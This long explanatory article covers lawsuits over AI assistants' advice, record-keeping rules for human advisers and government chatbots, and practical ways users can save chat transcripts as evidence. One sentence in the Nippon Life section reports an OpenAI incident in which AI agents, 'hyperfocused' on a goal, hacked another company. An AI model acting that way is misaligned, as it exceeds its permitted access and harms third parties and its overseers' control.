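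Nippon Life sued OpenAI for inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It could not sue for negligent misstatement because it had never relied on anything ChatGPT wrote.

The insurer's complaint also doesn't quote a transcript from Dela Torre's account. To show that ChatGPT had written her filings, the insurer pointed to their phrasing and layout and to a "scales of justice" icon that also appeared in ChatGPT's answers to the insurer's questions. One filing cited a case called *Carr v. Gateway*, with a reference that led to other cases. When the insurer asked ChatGPT whether it knew the case, ChatGPT gave the same false reference, the same year and a similar summary.

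The match is better evidence than most repeated answers, because two people are unlikely to invent the same wrong reference independently. But the insurer named the case in its question, and Dela Torre's filing was already on a public court docket, where an assistant with web search might have found it. Even a perfect match would show only who wrote the document. The claim that ChatGPT encouraged her to break the settlement depends on what she asked for and how it replied, which are both in her chat history.

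OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her own cases was the right person to deal with bad filings. Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises a related argument that a program which predicts likely outputs cannot have the knowledge needed to interfere with a contract.

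Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT, monitors chats and is responsible for the tool. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, the insurer also gave the court OpenAI's report on an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon Life says is hard to reconcile with describing ChatGPT as a predictor of words. Kalish thinks OpenAI wants to have it both ways, praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it gives legal advice. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a law textbook also helps people without knowing anything, but a textbook does not draft a motion for a particular reader's case.

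The motion was still undecided when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and no ruling has been reported since. The ruling could also matter to ordinary users. If the judge accepts that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre typed it into a chat, a user could similarly argue that OpenAI knew why they were asking. If the judge holds that nobody at the company knew, claims for negligent misstatement will be harder to bring.

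### Warnings, and a reader who did not believe the answer

*Walters v OpenAI*, a 2025 case in the US state of Georgia, concerned defamation, which is harming a person's reputation through a false statement. OpenAI is usually said to have won partly because its warnings made it unreasonable to take the output as fact, and partly because the person who received the false statement about Walters did not believe it. This account is worth checking against the court's order.

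If that account is right, the case offers only limited help to a provider sued over advice. A defamation claimant is complaining about what someone else was led to think of them, so there is little harm to compensate if the reader was not fooled. A person suing over advice has to show that they themselves believed it and acted on it. Their claim would still fail if they didn't believe the advice, and the transcript may contain evidence of that, such as a message saying "that can't be right" sent before they went ahead anyway.

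It can also help to keep messages in which the user expressed doubt. According to his complaint, Winters repeatedly asked ChatGPT between January and July 2025 whether it was certain that he did not need medical help. OpenAI could cite those messages as proof that he knew the answers might be wrong. His lawyers can argue that he followed the label by checking, and that the same product reassured him each time. A screenshot of only the final answer would leave out the evidence for both arguments.

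### Other claims and the records they need

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, and in its strict form the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Winters relies on both tests. A transcript is good evidence of whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect, because it shows how the product behaved in ordinary use. Weighing dangers against benefits requires evidence about what else the company could have built. His lawyers argue that OpenAI already blocks requests to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, so it could have stopped conversations about medical emergencies in the same way. To prove that such a block would have worked, they will probably need OpenAI's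 engineering records.

Stanford Law School's commentary argues that product liability suits the Nippon Life dispute better than the claims the insurer actually made, mainly because a court would not have to decide whether a program can practise law. It would only have to decide whether OpenAI released a product with foreseeable dangers that a better design would have reduced. OpenAI's disclaimers would also carry less weight, since a warning does not excuse an unreasonably dangerous design. The commentary concedes that no court had yet applied product liability to a generative AI system in this setting. Product liability also fits the insurer's loss badly, because it mainly covers injury and property damage, and Nippon Life's loss was legal fees.

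Consumer protection law covers how a company sells its product. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a notice from a privacy advocacy group. The main evidence for such a claim is advertising, product pages and public statements, and conversations serve as examples of what the marketing left out. A user who wants to bring one should keep whatever persuaded them to trust the assistant, and any subscription receipt. The remedy may be modest. Under California's unfair competition law, Winters is asking for his money back and for court orders that would change how OpenAI runs ChatGPT, and he seeks damages under other counts.

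The claim that an assistant is practising a profession without a licence depends most directly on the words of the conversation. Stanford Law School's commentary distinguishes comparing information from reaching a tailored conclusion about one person's legal position. By that test, explaining how settlements work is providing information, but telling Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong is giving legal advice. A transcript can show whether an answer was legal advice, provided it includes the user's questions and uploaded documents.

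Even then, an individual may gain little. Licensing laws exist mainly to let the authorities stop unlicensed practice, and people who want compensation usually have to use them to support another claim. Winters, for example, argues that OpenAI's breach of the medical licensing law creates a presumption that it was careless. Nippon Life faces a further difficulty because it chose an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish points out that a separate 1917 law forbids corporations to provide legal services, and thinks it is the more obvious fit.

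### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European users may soon have a clearer claim than American users when an assistant's advice injures them. As lawyers usually summarize it, the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from December 2026, counts software as a product, and lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so a claimant should check both the directive and the national law.

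On that outline, a European in Winters's position might have a claim, but someone who lost savings after bad investment advice would need another legal basis. The starting date also makes claims about older models harder, because a claimant may have to show when the provider put the version they used on the market. Providers will probably argue that a wrong answer is only wrong information, not a defect in the software. A transcript would help counter that argument if it showed a pattern, such as continued reassurance as the user described worsening symptoms, because a pattern looks more like a fault in the product than one mistaken sentence.

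The power to order disclosure could matter most. Users would still need their own records, because without evidence of the conversation they would have trouble making the claim look plausible in the first place.

### What the user can prove and what only the provider holds

A transcript will often decide a claim that depends on the exact words exchanged. It shows whether the assistant gave the advice, whether the user mentioned the fact that made it dangerous, and whether a specific warning came with it. It can also preserve the advice when the user has died and can no longer describe it. Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025 after following ChatGPT's medical advice, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the family's lawyers.

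Records made by other people can support the transcript. Winters told his hospital doctors that ChatGPT was his main source of medical answers, and his occupational therapists wrote in their notes that it had given him unreliable or incomplete information. These notes date from well before the lawsuit, so it would be hard for OpenAI to suggest that he invented his reliance on ChatGPT to sue.

But no transcript can explain why the assistant answered as it did. The missing evidence lies with the provider, and in a case like Winters's it would include:

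- **Model version:** the exact version of GPT-4o that wrote each reply, since OpenAI updated the model several times while he was using it.
- **Hidden instructions:** the text that a provider adds to a conversation out of the user's sight, along with whatever ChatGPT's memory supplied on that day.
- **Safety scores:** by the complaint's account, OpenAI's systems rate each message for risk, and no conversation with Winters ever triggered a block.
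- **Test results:** what OpenAI's own testing had found about medical answers before release, and what its staff did about it.

Outsiders can fill a small part of this gap. Winters's lawyers cite an independent test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers collected 960 of its responses to cases written by clinicians, and it failed to recognise more than half of the emergencies. This suggests a weakness in OpenAI's health products generally, but it cannot show what GPT-4o was likely to tell Winters in the summer of 2025.

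Testing the old model itself is becoming harder. When Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI responded that he had used a version of ChatGPT that is "no longer available", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Developers can still use GPT-4o, without ChatGPT's memory or hidden instructions, but that access is due to end in January 2027. Winters has asked the court to make OpenAI destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it. Destroying the model would prevent other people with claims over its advice from testing it.

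## Where records of advice are already required

General assistants fall outside most of the laws that make advisers keep records. The closest official precedent concerns the chatbots that government agencies run. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) makes twenty recommendations about online tools that explain the law to the public. ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, is an independent federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure but cannot compel them to follow its advice. The last three paragraphs deal with reliance:

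- Paragraph 18: agencies should let users obtain a written record of their exchange with the tool, with date and time stamps.
- Paragraph 19: agencies should consider whether relying on the tool in good faith should protect a user from penalties, and should announce their position prominently.
- Paragraph 20: an agency that thinks it can depart from what the tool told someone should make that clear to users, including in the written record itself.

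Under these paragraphs, a taxpayer would receive a dated document showing the question, the answer and how far the agency would stand by it.

### Why users need their own copy

ACUS was worried about answers that look personal, because people who type in their own circumstances may wrongly assume that the tool has considered all of them. Meanwhile, agencies generally hold that nobody can rely on the answer.

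The recommendations grew out of a study that ACUS commissioned from two law professors, who interviewed the officials responsible for the most developed tools. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) reports that some officials thought people did not really rely on the answers, because anyone taking a legal position would have to file a form first. All the officials interviewed agreed that users could not legally rely on the answers. One acknowledged that the agency's tool carried no general disclaimer telling users so. None of the agencies offered a public archive where people could look up the answer its tool gave on an earlier date.

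The officials were also confident that the answers were correct, because agency staff had vetted them all. Blank and Osofsky found that vetted answers could still mislead. The Interactive Tax Assistant, a question-and-answer tool from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), told users they could deduct the cost of artificial teeth but left out the legal condition that the teeth must correct a deformity caused by, for example, an injury or disease. If the IRS later adds the condition, a taxpayer who acted on the old answer cannot retrieve that answer. Blank and Osofsky therefore wanted a downloadable record of every question and response, with the date.

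They also wanted more than ACUS adopted. They thought an agency should be bound by statements its tool makes identically to everyone, and that reasonable reliance on any answer should be a defence against penalties. ACUS kept the proposal for a written record but asked agencies only to "consider" the defence. An agency can therefore give users a record, announce that it will not honour the answer, and still comply fully with the recommendation.

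A record of only the final answer would omit part of what misled the user. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) describes a survey about a man with breathing difficulties who leaves a smoke-filled city on his doctor's advice and wonders whether he can deduct the travel costs. Of the 176 people who read the IRS's printed guidance, 77% concluded that he could not, compared with 53% of the 174 who answered the Interactive Tax Assistant's questions. The printed guidance rules out trips for general health even when a doctor recommends them, but the tool shows this rule only to users who answer an earlier question in a particular way. The survey shows that the questions a tool asks or skips affect what people believe they were told, though not which group was right, because the law on the man's case is uncertain.

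### What agency chatbots do now

No known agency chatbot does everything in paragraphs 18 to 20. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant may come closest in the United States. Blank and Osofsky wrote that it gave taxpayers no downloadable record until ACUS adopted its recommendation in June 2022, which implies that the IRS then added one. The tool's final screen also carried a notice about one kind of penalty relief, but not the others.

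GOV.UK Chat, which the British government launched in its app in May 2026, uses Anthropic's Claude models to write answers from government web pages and links to the pages it used. According to Which?, a consumer organisation, users can see their conversations for 90 days, while the government keeps logs for 12 months. Government Digital Service's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) warns that users who clear their chats lose access to them immediately. The government still has its copy, and users can ask for a copy of their personal data under the privacy notice, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025).

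These periods are short for tax questions. Suppose a landlord asks in June 2026 about rent received in the current tax year. The visible history would disappear in September 2026 and the server copy in June 2027, but the tax return is not due until the end of January 2028. The landlord would have no official record of the answer when they filed, or later if the tax authority, HMRC, questioned the return.

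LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from a group that campaigns for taxpayers on low incomes, shows why someone might need a record of a chatbot's advice. The chatbot told LITRG staff that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. LITRG advised users to take screenshots of the answers.

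The Government Digital Service's terms of use make users responsible for checking the accuracy of answers and do not address users who relied on an answer in good faith. Which? explains that HMRC may be bound by its own wrong advice only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to get a penalty cancelled, because the app repeatedly displays reminders to check its answers.

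Some public bodies keep transcripts only for their own use. Croydon Council in London uses transcripts from its AI assistant to review accuracy and improve services, and deletes them after 28 days. It also anonymises them, which protects residents' privacy but means the council could not find a resident's conversation if that resident asked for it.

### Written advice in American tax law

Under section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, the IRS must cancel a penalty that results from its own wrong advice if the advice was in writing, answered a specific written request and was reasonable to rely on. The taxpayer must also have supplied adequate and accurate information. A 2004 IRS notice told claimants to attach copies of their original request and the reply. The relief covers only the penalty, so the taxpayer still owes the tax and interest.

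A chatbot transcript is much like this pair of documents, since it has a written question and a written answer. But the IRS (1990) regulations describe the advice as coming from "an officer or employee" acting in an official capacity, and a program is neither an officer nor an employee. The notice on the Interactive Tax Assistant's final screen concerns the same rule.

A transcript could still help a taxpayer show reasonable cause and good faith, which is a more flexible defence. In Cauble's example, the tool wrongly leads a recent graduate to believe that the cost of an MBA is deductible. The graduate cannot claim the deduction, but can try to avoid a penalty with this defence, and reliance on informal guidance is one factor in whether it succeeds. The IRS's internal manual allows relief even for wrong oral advice. Courts have been less sympathetic to people who blame commercial software.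 Gray Reed (2025), a law firm, notes that several taxpayers have failed to escape penalties this way, and that in one case the Tax Court called TurboTax only as good as the information entered. A full transcript would show what the user entered, which could support or defeat the defence.

Taxpayers who want certainty can pay for a letter ruling, in which the IRS gives its view of a particular transaction. They must first describe all the relevant facts in writing. If the description is complete and they carry out the transaction as described, they can generally rely on the ruling. The IRS can accept this because the file shows what it knew when it answered. A general AI assistant often answers knowing only a few of the facts, and a transcript at least shows which ones.

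### The EU's idea of a durable medium

EU consumer law sometimes requires businesses to give customers information on a "durable medium", which must let customers store information addressed personally to them, consult it for as long as its purpose requires, and reproduce it unchanged. Paper, emails and files on a hard disk all qualify.

The EU's Court of Justice has applied the test to websites. In *Content Services* (2012), it held that emailing customers a link to a page on the seller's own site was not enough, because the seller could alter the page. In *BAWAG* (2017), it accepted that a bank's online mailbox could qualify if customers could store and reproduce the messages and the bank could not change or delete them for an adequate period. It is doubtful that a conversation in an assistant's chat history would pass, because the provider controls the page and may delete old chats. A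 file the user has downloaded is much more likely to pass. GOV.UK Chat's 90 days would probably be too short for a tax question, if the test applied to it.

The Consumer Rights Directive covers most online sales to consumers in the EU. Since 2022, it has required sellers to tell customers, before a purchase, about any online means of contact they provide that guarantees customers can keep written correspondence, with its date and time, on a durable medium. This does not give customers a right to a transcript, because sellers do not have to make every chat window keep a record. Sellers must also confirm the contract on a durable medium, but the confirmation need not include what a chatbot told the customer beforehand.

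### What human advisers must keep

Investment firms in the EU have some of the strictest record-keeping duties. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, a firm that advises a retail client must normally send them a statement on a durable medium before the transaction, setting out the advice and explaining how it suits the client's objectives and circumstances. Firms must also record telephone calls and keep electronic messages about client orders, including conversations that were meant to lead to an order but did not.

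American brokers must keep the business messages they send and receive, mainly so that inspectors can review them. The Securities and Exchange Commission has imposed well over $1 billion in penalties on firms whose staff discussed business on private messaging apps that the firms did not archive. A customer who wants to see the messages usually has to file a claim and request them in discovery.

German law requires doctors to promptly record the treatment and what they told the patient about it. If the notes omit an essential measure, a court will presume that the doctor did not take it. The doctor therefore bears the burden of a missing record, whereas a person who relied on an AI assistant bears it themselves. German patients can also get a copy of their notes, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the first copy must be free even if the patient wants it in order to sue.

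| Record | Who keeps it | For how long | Whether the client can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability statement for EU investment advice | The firm, and the client who receives it | At least five years for the firm's copy | Yes, the firm must send it |
| Calls and messages about client orders in the EU | The firm | Five years, or seven if the regulator asks | Yes, on request |
| US brokers' business messages | The broker | At least three years | Usually only through discovery |
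| German medical notes | The doctor or hospital | Ten years after treatment ends | Yes, with narrow exceptions |

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires records, but for a different purpose. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score people for credit or screen job applicants, must automatically log events while they run. The logs are meant to help the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) spot risks and monitor its performance. Both must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can ask to see them.

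The Act gives the person whose application the system handled no matching right to the logs, though they can ask the deployer to explain certain decisions. The Act does not specify what a log must contain for most kinds of system, so a company might comply without saving the words a user read. A general assistant that answers a question about savings or medicines is not high-risk merely because someone relies on the answer.

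The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### How far the comparison with human advisers holds

An investment adviser knows the client, holds a licence and answers to a regulator who can inspect the files. Providers of general assistants disclaim any such relationship, and some of the duties make little sense without it, such as explaining how advice suits a client's objectives, which requires asking about them first. Requiring a provider to keep every conversation for five or ten years because a few concern pensions or medicines would also mean storing a great deal of private material that nobody will ever need as evidence.

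The case for giving users a copy depends less on a professional relationship. ACUS recommended copies for tools whose operators deny that anyone can rely on them. Its reason was that people type in their own facts and take the reply as an answer about themselves. That reason applies more strongly to an assistant that can discuss someone's laboratory results and remember them the following month than to a tax tool with fixed menus. Keeping a record also takes less work than it does for a human adviser, because a doctor has to stop and write notes, whereas a conversation with an assistant is already text.

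A government agency is arguably a special case, because the agency that answers a question may later impose the penalty. It would be unjust for it to punish someone for following its answer when the agency holds the only copy. A company like OpenAI does not fine its users, and their disputes will often be with someone else, such as a tax office or an employer. This weakens the argument for copying paragraph 19, but users still need the record to show a third party why they acted as they did.

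Providers might be more willing to copy paragraph 20, since it would let them print their disclaimer on every exported record. This should not worry users much, because a disclaimer on a file downloaded after the harm shows the provider's position but not that the user had seen it before acting.

The scope of the present rules is also odd if their purpose is to protect people who rely on advice. In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's financial regulators, reminded investment firms that their MiFID II duties still apply when they use AI. A bank whose chatbot recommends a fund to a retail client must therefore send that client a suitability statement and keep its own copy. If the same person gets the same recommendation from a general assistant, they have only their chat history.

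## Capturing the conversation

Because most record-keeping rules do not cover general assistants, users who want an advice record have to make it themselves, and they first need to know what to put in it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposed a test for records of decisions. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to do four things:

- explain why someone made the decision
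- tell how far anyone can rely on it
- work through it again, or see exactly why that is impossible
- challenge it

The record must also be true, even if the decision was wrong, because a good record of a bad decision helps other people find the mistake. Brandes was writing about organisations, with examples such as releasing an image for a campaign, and has not tested whether readers do better with such records. The test still suits advice, because a person who acts on an answer also treats an open question as settled.

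In this invented example, a traveller asks a general assistant on 2 March 2026 whether they can claim a refund up to 14 days after cancelling a €480 hotel booking. The assistant says yes and cites one page on the hotel's website. The traveller cancels that evening and later requests the refund, which the hotel refuses on 12 March.

### What the record has to contain

Brandes derives ten questions that a record must answer and justifies each by showing which of the four uses would be impossible without an answer. The same method shows why an advice record needs each item below.

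The first thing to record is the question, with the facts the user supplied. Without it, nobody can tell what the assistant said "yes" to. If the traveller typed that they had booked a flexible rate, the answer looks careless, but if they left the rate out, the assistant lacked a fact it needed.

The record needs the whole answer, including any warnings. Brandes asks for an explicit statement of what a decision does not establish, since people tend to read decisions too broadly. For example, "You can claim a refund within 14 days" does not establish that the hotel will pay.

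Recording the date, time and time zone lets a reader compare the answer with the rules in force at that moment. It also shows that the answer came before the action.

The product and model name identify what wrote the answer, but the on-screen label may not show the exact model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6.2 is becoming available in ordinary chats under the existing labels "Instant" and "Thinking". The record should also name the user's plan, since subscribers and free users can get different models.

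The record should also list any uploaded files and the settings that shaped the answer, such as memory, standing instructions, connected apps and web search. Even then, nobody could reproduce the conversation exactly, but Brandes accepts this if the record states which parts can't be repeated and why.

The sources that the assistant showed help a reader work out whether it misread a correct page or repeated a mistake on the page.

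Finally, the record needs a note of what the user decided and did. Brandes treats a model's output as evidence and asks for a separate statement of who adopted it. A transcript usually stops at the answer, so it would not show that the traveller cancelled, or why. The note can also include anything else the user checked and what they would have done if the answer had been different, which a claimant may have to prove. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision, and a day is a sensible deadline for the note too.

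It also helps to write down where to complain and the deadline for doing so, because the conversation is unlikely to include them. Brandes examined 25 published explanations of why online platforms had restricted content or accounts, and none included a way to challenge the decision.

### Six ways to capture a conversation

No method of capture keeps everything on this list. The table compares the main ones.

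| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | Times and model names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved history | The conversation as the app displays it | Everything, once the user or a workspace policy deletes the chat | ChatGPT users were still asking for message times in August 2026; model labels can be vague |
| Account export | Every chat that still exists in the account | Deleted chats and, in some Claude exports, the contents of uploaded files | Times in varying detail; the providers do not promise model names |
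| Shared link | Usually the messages up to the moment of sharing | Later messages and, in Claude, attached files | The providers promise neither |
| Copied text | The exact words that the user selected | Everything else, often including the layout and links | Only what the user adds |
| PDF | The page roughly as it looked | Sometimes sources and parts of long passages | Whatever the page shows, and perhaps the date of printing |
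| Screenshot | The exact appearance, including notices on the screen | Anything outside the frame | Often a clock without a date; a model label if it is in the frame |

#### Saved history

Chat history saves automatically, but how long it lasts depends on the account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that ordinary and archived chats stay until the user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them. Nobody, including OpenAI's support staff, can restore a deleted chat. Some institutions keep chats for much less time. Williams College's *Saving Gemini Chats* warns that Gemini chats disappear three months after they are created.

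Spoken conversations need extra care. Google saves transcripts and audio from Gemini Live, its voice feature, in the user's activity history if the "Keep Activity" setting is on.

ChatGPT's history also makes it hard to tell when advice was given. In *Please implement time stamps*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, CrowLeigh asked for a date and time on each message because they often went back to old chats about health and pet care. The reply was sympathetic but gave no timeline. In August 2026 another post, *Feature Request*, asked for the same thing. Until OpenAI adds timestamps, users have to write the time down themselves.

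#### Account exports

A ChatGPT export is a ZIP file containing the conversations as data files, along with a viewer for reading and searching them in a browser. Users who cannot sign in can request their data through OpenAI's Privacy Portal. Someone who used ChatGPT without an account has nothing to export and should copy the answer before closing the page.

ChatGPT's export includes a time for every conversation and for many individual messages, according to a commenter on Hacker News. The commenter's script shows dates in UTC, so a chat that began at half past midnight in Berlin on 3 March would appear under 2 March. A one-day error could matter when a refund depends on counting days.

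According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, users can request an export on the web or in the desktop app but not on a phone, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Members of Team and Enterprise plans can export their own chats if an owner has allowed it, but the export leaves out the contents of files they uploaded. It appears to include the dates each chat began and last changed, since *claude search*, an independent tool, can sort exported chats by either date.

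Users export Gemini chats through Takeout, Google's general download service, where it is easy to tick the wrong box. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* explains that the box marked "Gemini" covers only Gems, which are customised versions of the assistant, and that the chats are under "My Activity". Users can also schedule regular exports, which comes closest to an automatic record. Emailed download links expire after seven days.

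Two users who examined Gemini's export described it differently. Thinking Aides' *Gem's Hidden Gem* reported complete transcripts, attached files and full times with time zones. Krausality's *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025) found a single list of separate questions and answers, with no titles and nothing to show which conversation each pair belonged to. Both accounts can be true, because the words and times may survive while the user has to guess how the messages fitted together, which is hard if two conversations overlapped. Google may also have changed the format since then.

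An export contains every chat in the account and may not arrive straight away, so it works better as a backup than as the first copy.

#### Shared links

A shared link is convenient for showing a conversation to an adviser, but its survival depends on the user's account and the provider. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation also removes its link, and deleting the account removes all its conversation links. According to Google's help page as of April 2026, Gemini links expire after six months by default, or earlier if any part of the chat is deleted, even automatically. Links also depend on the provider's servers, and Anthropic's *Unable to view shared chats on claude.ai* (2025) records a December 2025 fault that took about 50 minutes to resolve.

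The person who opens a shared link may see less than the user saw. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* explains that links leave out attached files and the raw data that Claude retrieved from connected tools. If the traveller had uploaded a booking confirmation, an adviser could read Claude's conclusions about it but not check them against the document. According to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, people invited by email to view a Claude chat also cannot copy it into their own accounts.

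ChatGPT conversation links are anonymous by default, and Google does not add the user's name to Gemini links. This protects privacy, but the link alone does not show who asked the question.

#### Text, PDFs and screenshots

Copying the text is quick and works in any assistant, but the user has to select both sides of the conversation. The Williams College guide recommends scrolling to the end of a Gemini chat, clicking "Copy response" and pasting the result into a document. Judging by its name, that button copies one response, so the user should check that the document also includes the questions and earlier answers.

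Geekflare's *Your ChatGPT Work is Now Downloadable* describes a PDF download, with linked citations, for ChatGPT's deep research reports, which are long answers built from many web sources. AI Toolbox's *How to Save ChatGPT as PDF* (2026) says that ordinary chats have no such button, so users must print the page to a PDF from their browser. For Claude chats, freeCodeCamp calls browser printing the quickest way to make a PDF.

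According to ChatGPT Exporter's *How to Download ChatGPT to PDF in 2026* (2026), browser printing can leave out web sources, cut off long blocks of code and include the sidebar, which may show the titles of unrelated chats. The company sells a rival method, so it has a reason to stress these problems, but users can check for them by opening the PDF before they close the chat.

Newer answers are harder to capture on one page. OpenAI introduced interactive elements such as calculators with GPT-6 in October 2026, and a PDF or screenshot can show a calculator with only one set of numbers. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still working and then add more findings, so an early screenshot may miss a later correction or exception.

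For most people, the best routine is to copy the full text and save a PDF as soon as the answer is complete, take a screenshot of any notice or label the PDF missed, and then request an export. The early copies preserve the wording in case the conversation later changes, and the export adds timestamps that the user did not enter.

### Edited questions and repeated answers

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can edit any of their messages and retry any answer. Either action creates a branch, an alternative version of the conversation from that point on. The app normally displays one version at a time. Suppose the traveller first got a no, then clicked "retry" and got a yes. A copy of the visible conversation would contain only the yes. If the provider's copy later showed both, the traveller would appear to have kept trying until they got the answer they wanted.

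OpenAI has changed how users get back to the other versions. In April 2026, j_dub complained in *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT* that the arrows for switching between versions had gone, and someone explained in reply that they were missing only from the phone app. In August, a user signing as Andy wrote in *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour* that after editing a message on a computer, they could no longer reach the earlier version. They had started copying important passages into an email draft before editing them. By September, according to *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, users could open an older version only as a new chat, and the feature had disappeared from temporary chats.

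An export may still include the hidden versions. Another user in Andy's discussion said that the data file contains every question and answer in a tree, and Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* also described a branching structure in February 2026. Neither source shows whether OpenAI's current viewer displays all the branches, so a user may have to search the data file itself.

Gemini may permanently replace a message when the user edits it. Artificial Ideas' *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that it did so as of May 2026, while Claude and ChatGPT kept both versions. An AI model drafted that guide, and its description of ChatGPT is already out of date, so users should test this on an unimportant chat first.

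The simplest way to avoid the problem is to add a new message instead of editing an old one. Users who have already edited or retried something important should save every version. ChatGPT's "Branch in a new chat" option is safer than editing because it copies the conversation so far into a parallel chat and leaves the original unchanged, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* describes.

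### Excerpts and temporary chats

ChatGPT and Gemini both let users share a single answer. This is useful for a recipe but risky for advice, because a single answer can leave out earlier warnings and facts the user supplied. Users who want to highlight one passage can send it along with the full conversation.

According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users cannot reopen a temporary chat from their history after leaving it unless they saved it first. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, but that copy does not appear in the user's history.

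Before the first message of a temporary chat, the user chooses whether ChatGPT may use their memories, standing instructions and plugins. If they later save the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and follows the account's usual settings, whatever they chose at the start. A saved conversation can therefore contain some answers written with personal information and some without. The record should include the original choice and when the user saved the chat.

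### Summaries written by the assistant

If a user waits until a dispute begins to ask the assistant what it said, the reply will be a new piece of writing, not a copy of the original advice. In a new conversation, the model may have only fragments of the old one. The wording of the question can also influence the reply. For example, a user who asks "Why did you tell me I'd get a refund?" implies that the assistant said so.

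It is unclear how often such summaries are wrong, but a reader cannot detect the errors from the summary alone. Brandes similarly argues that any record written after the event may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a later justification. In one experiment, Brandes took a fictional record that accurately reported a split vote and rewrote it to show that everyone had agreed. The false version passed all four automatic checks and read like a good record. Only comparing it with the original voting log would have exposed it. Likewise, only the transcript would reveal that a summary had turned "yes, unless your rate has other terms" into "yes".

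A form with a box for every item does not solve this. One of the real platform statements that Brandes examined had only the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. An assistant could similarly fill every box of an advice record with vague or invented details.

Even a full copy made by an assistant needs checking. Syracuse University's *Export Your Claude Chats to Email* shows users how to have Claude open their old chats and email them the contents. This helps someone about to lose access to an account, but Claude could omit or reword something as it copies the text, so the user should compare the email with the original while both still exist. A summary is still useful as a guide to a long transcript, provided the user dates the summary and keeps it with the transcript.

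### A poor record and a good one

Two possible records of the traveller's conversation appear below. All the details are invented.

| Item | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Question and facts | Missing | Full text: a €480 flexible-rate booking, made directly with the hotel, for a stay from 20 March |
| Answer | A cropped screenshot: "Yes, you can claim a refund up to 14 days after cancelling" | Full text and PDF, including that sentence |
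| Warnings | Cropped out | "Promotional rates may have different terms. Check your booking confirmation." |
| Date and time | A phone clock showing 20:16, with no date | 2 March 2026, 20:14, Central European Time (UTC+1) |
| Product and model | "The AI" | The assistant's name, the model label on the screen and the free plan |
| Files and settings | Missing | No files; web search and memory on; no edited messages or repeated answers |
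| Source | Missing | The address of the hotel's cancellation page and a copy saved that evening |
| Decision and action | A note written on 13 March: "It promised I'd get my €480 back" | A note written on 2 March at 20:40: "Cancelled at 20:31 because I can still claim the money. Otherwise I would have kept the room." |
| Result | "Hotel refused" | The cancellation email and the hotel's refusal of 12 March, with its reasons |

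Suppose the hotel's reason is that the 14 days on its page refer to how long it takes to pay a refund, and that guests must ask for one when they cancel. With the good record, an adviser can compare the page with the answer. If the page was clear, the assistant misread it, and the traveller has little basis for a complaint against the hotel. If the page was ambiguous, the traveller can show the hotel its own wording and argue that an ordinary guest could have read it the same way. The poor record supports neither conclusion, because it lacks the page and does not establish that the answer came before the cancellation.

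The good record also includes the advice to check the booking confirmation, which hurts the traveller's case. The hotel or the assistant's provider could argue that a careful person would have checked it before giving up a €480 room. The traveller can reply that the warning was about promotional rates and that they had said theirs was flexible. The cropped screenshot leaves out the warning, but it also leaves out the traveller's statement that their rate was flexible.

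The two notes about the decision also differ. In the one from 13 March, the traveller changed "you can claim" to "it promised" after learning that the money was gone. The note from 2 March is more believable because the traveller had no dispute to win then. Making the good record before cancelling might have prevented the loss, since saving the hotel's page would have given the traveller a reason to read it.

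## Saving the sources behind an answer

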